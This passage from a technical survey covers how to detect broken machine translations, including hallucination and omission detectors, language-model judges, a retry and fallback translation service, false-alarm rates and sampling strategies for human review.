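BLASER-QE, which compares meaning using an encoder trained on many languages, scores best in both columns. XNLI falls almost to chance. Methods that rely on an outside model decline the most because that model has seen little text in these languages. The translation model's own confidence remains nearly as informative as before.

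Dale and colleagues also produced artificial failures by weakening the translation model's connection to the source. Between natural and artificial omissions, ALTI-T's detection score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 while XNLI's rose from 0.65 to 0.69, putting XNLI ahead. The MetricX-24 developers damaged translations differently, by deleting words from finished ones, but this result is still a reason to test detectors on natural omissions as well.

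HalOmi doesn't cover every defect. Dale and colleagues discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language, and their settings prevented the model from repeating any run of four tokens. All the translations came from one model.

Later work addresses some of these gaps. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses HalOmi to test a word aligner built to find both kinds of defect. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, by Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, evaluates language models as detectors because existing methods work well mainly for languages with plenty of data. The older collections may also be too easy for current translation models. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, Alibaba researchers argued in October 2025 that many models almost never hallucinate on existing benchmarks but often do on harder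 material.

### Language models as judges

A language model can list the errors it finds in a translation when given the source text and the name of the requested language. In principle, this covers every defect in the first table. But Lavie and colleagues found that language models in WMT's 2025 evaluation task were strong at ranking whole systems, while a check on live output has to judge single segments. Reference-based metrics were better at judging segments, but they can't replace the language model because a live system has no reference translation.

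A second part of the task asked participants to mark the errors within a translation. Lavie and colleagues report that it was still difficult to detect errors accurately and to balance missing errors against marking correct text as wrong. Performance also varied across languages. Because the official results of the 2026 task leave out the challenge sets, a judge can rank highly even if it overrates empty or wrong-language text.

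In the literary translation study by Tan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged output from four models and professional translators marked errors in output from the same models, so the two can be compared. The table shows the scores before any revision.

| Translation model | Judge's score | Human MQM score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | 41.8 |
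| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.2 | 19.1 |

The two rankings differ only at the top, where the human scores are less than a point apart. The large difference in score levels may partly reflect how Tan and colleagues scaled the human scores, which they don't specify.

Agreement on individual errors was much lower. In one experiment, the translation models listed the errors in their own drafts before revising them. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors and the judge listed 643. Only 4% of DeepSeek's errors matched the judge's in category, severity and approximate position. A system that accepts or rejects a sentence because of one listed error would therefore behave very differently depending on which model lists the errors, though this result doesn't show which list was better.

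Tan and colleagues warn that such judges sometimes fail to penalise omissions, so they also computed BLEU and flagged length ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. They instruct the judge to mark every omission, but with focus sentence prompting that instruction can't help when a whole sentence is missing.

Asking a language model to improve a flagged translation is not a reliable fix either. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its own drafts under a general instruction, the human MQM score rose by 7.8 points, but the score for accuracy alone fell by 0.6. In direct comparisons, translators preferred the revised version's accuracy in 50% of passages and the draft's in 16%, so revision evidently fixes some errors of meaning. But most of the improvement was in fluency and style. If a paragraph is missing, a new translation is safer than a revision, which may only make the gap harder to notice.

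### Retry and fallback in a live service

Yu (2026), in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation*, describes a web service that checks language-model translations while they arrive. The service divides a long document into chunks of several paragraphs and handles each chunk as follows:

1. It holds back the first 64 characters and looks for untranslated source text or pieces of its own instructions. If it finds any, the reader never sees them.
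2. When the model finishes, the service rejects output that is empty, cut off at the length limit or blocked by a content filter. It also rejects output with long stretches of the source language or with most of its content missing.
3. After a failure, it tries another model. It tries each model at most once, stops after six failures in a row without progress and has 240 seconds for the whole request.
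4. If the connection breaks, it keeps the complete paragraphs, and sometimes complete sentences, and sends only the rest of the source to the next model.
5. If the language models all fail, it uses ordinary machine translation and tells the reader so.

The check for missing content was added after the model returned one fluent paragraph for a chunk of 30 paragraphs. That output passed every existing check, and the saved document had 600 paragraphs instead of 629. The length ratio for the whole document would have been about 0.95, well within Tan and colleagues' limits. Comparing paragraph counts for the chunk alone would have made the loss obvious.

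The new rule applies to chunks with at least 400 characters and at least four paragraphs or similar blocks. It rejects a translation only if fewer than 70% of the paragraphs remain and the translation has less than 15% as many characters as the source. This stops a repeat of the incident, but not a translation that ends halfway without an error message. If a chunk has 30 paragraphs of equal length and the model translates only 15, the translation may still have about 50% as many characters as the source, so the service accepts it.

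After such a rejection, the service translates the whole chunk again, because the surviving paragraph could come from the end of the source, and continuing from it would put the text out of order. An earlier version kept complete sentences after an interruption without identifying which paragraph they belonged to, and it silently skipped a source sentence.

The evaluation tests whether the software follows its rules. A public copy passed all 38 tests and gave the intended answer in 14 hand-written cases, accepting the good outputs and rejecting the broken ones. Yu wrote those cases to fit the rules, so they can't show how the checks perform on real translations. Yu didn't measure translation quality, how often real failures occur, what share of them the checks find, or what share of good translations the checks reject.

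### Good translations that fail a check

When failures are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 translations are broken, and a check flags 90% of the broken ones and 2% of the good ones. It flags 90 broken translations and 1,998 good ones, so only about 4% of its warnings are correct.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does with the flagged translation. If the system tries again, a false alarm adds only a little time. In the repair experiment by Guerreiro and colleagues, a third of the flagged translations had been correct, and almost all of these were still correct after the replacement. If the system deletes the translation or sets its score to 0, a false alarm does real damage because a correct translation is lost or scored as worthless.

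Short texts often cause false alarms. Dale and colleagues cite *Kemet.*, an ancient name for Egypt, which the model correctly left unchanged in Spanish. Its log-probability was −2.76, lower than the −2.18 of a real hallucination in the same set of examples. A check for copied source text could also flag it. Yu lists short inputs, proper names and mixed languages as causes of false alarms. To avoid some of these alarms, the service ignores short runs of English and identifies leftover Japanese by its kana, because Chinese and Japanese share many other characters.

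Length limits have to suit the language pair. A complete Chinese translation of an English text may have only a third as many characters, so a minimum length ratio of 0.8 would reject nearly every translation. Developers can measure the usual ratios on human translations, but the limits must be much wider than those in He and colleagues' training penalty, which were meant for choosing among eight candidates.

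Some translations are also short for a good reason. A translation of the train warning for a departure board might read *Graz train: 9 am, new platform, no dining car*, which has nine words, a length ratio of 0.53, and everything a passenger needs. If the user asked for a summary or a subtitle, a check for omissions tests the wrong thing. In a milder case from HalOmi, a Spanish translation left out *in a way* from a sentence about televisions made *in a way to please the general public*. The annotators marked an omission because they counted missing words, but the meaning is practically the same.

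The language check may be unreliable for rare languages. If a program recognises only 80% of correct text in a language, it will flag 200 of every 1,000 good translations, far more than are likely to be in the wrong language. Developers can measure this error rate beforehand by running the program on human-written text in that language. If the rate is too high, they can flag only output that the program confidently identifies as the source language or another common language such as English.

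### Reading a sample

Bilingual readers who see the source can find every defect in the first table. Without the source, an attentive reader of English would probably notice only the loop and the German copy.

Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling. A random sample of 300 translations has a 95% chance of including at least one broken translation if 1% are broken, but if only 0.1% are broken, the sample needs to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Reading the translations that the checks rate worst is much more efficient, but it can't reveal a defect that all the checks miss. Dale and colleagues therefore combined the worst-rated translations with randomly chosen ones, and developers can do the same.

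Readers don't always agree either. Guerreiro and colleagues had two translators annotate the same 400 outputs and measured their agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for wholly detached hallucinations, 0.86 for loops and 0.73 for incomplete translations, but only 0.45 for largely detached hallucinations and 0.42 for wrong names. A second reader is therefore most useful for translations that are partly right.

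If a translation model was trained on a metric, the sample should also include its highest-scoring outputs, because they may contain a new kind of broken translation.
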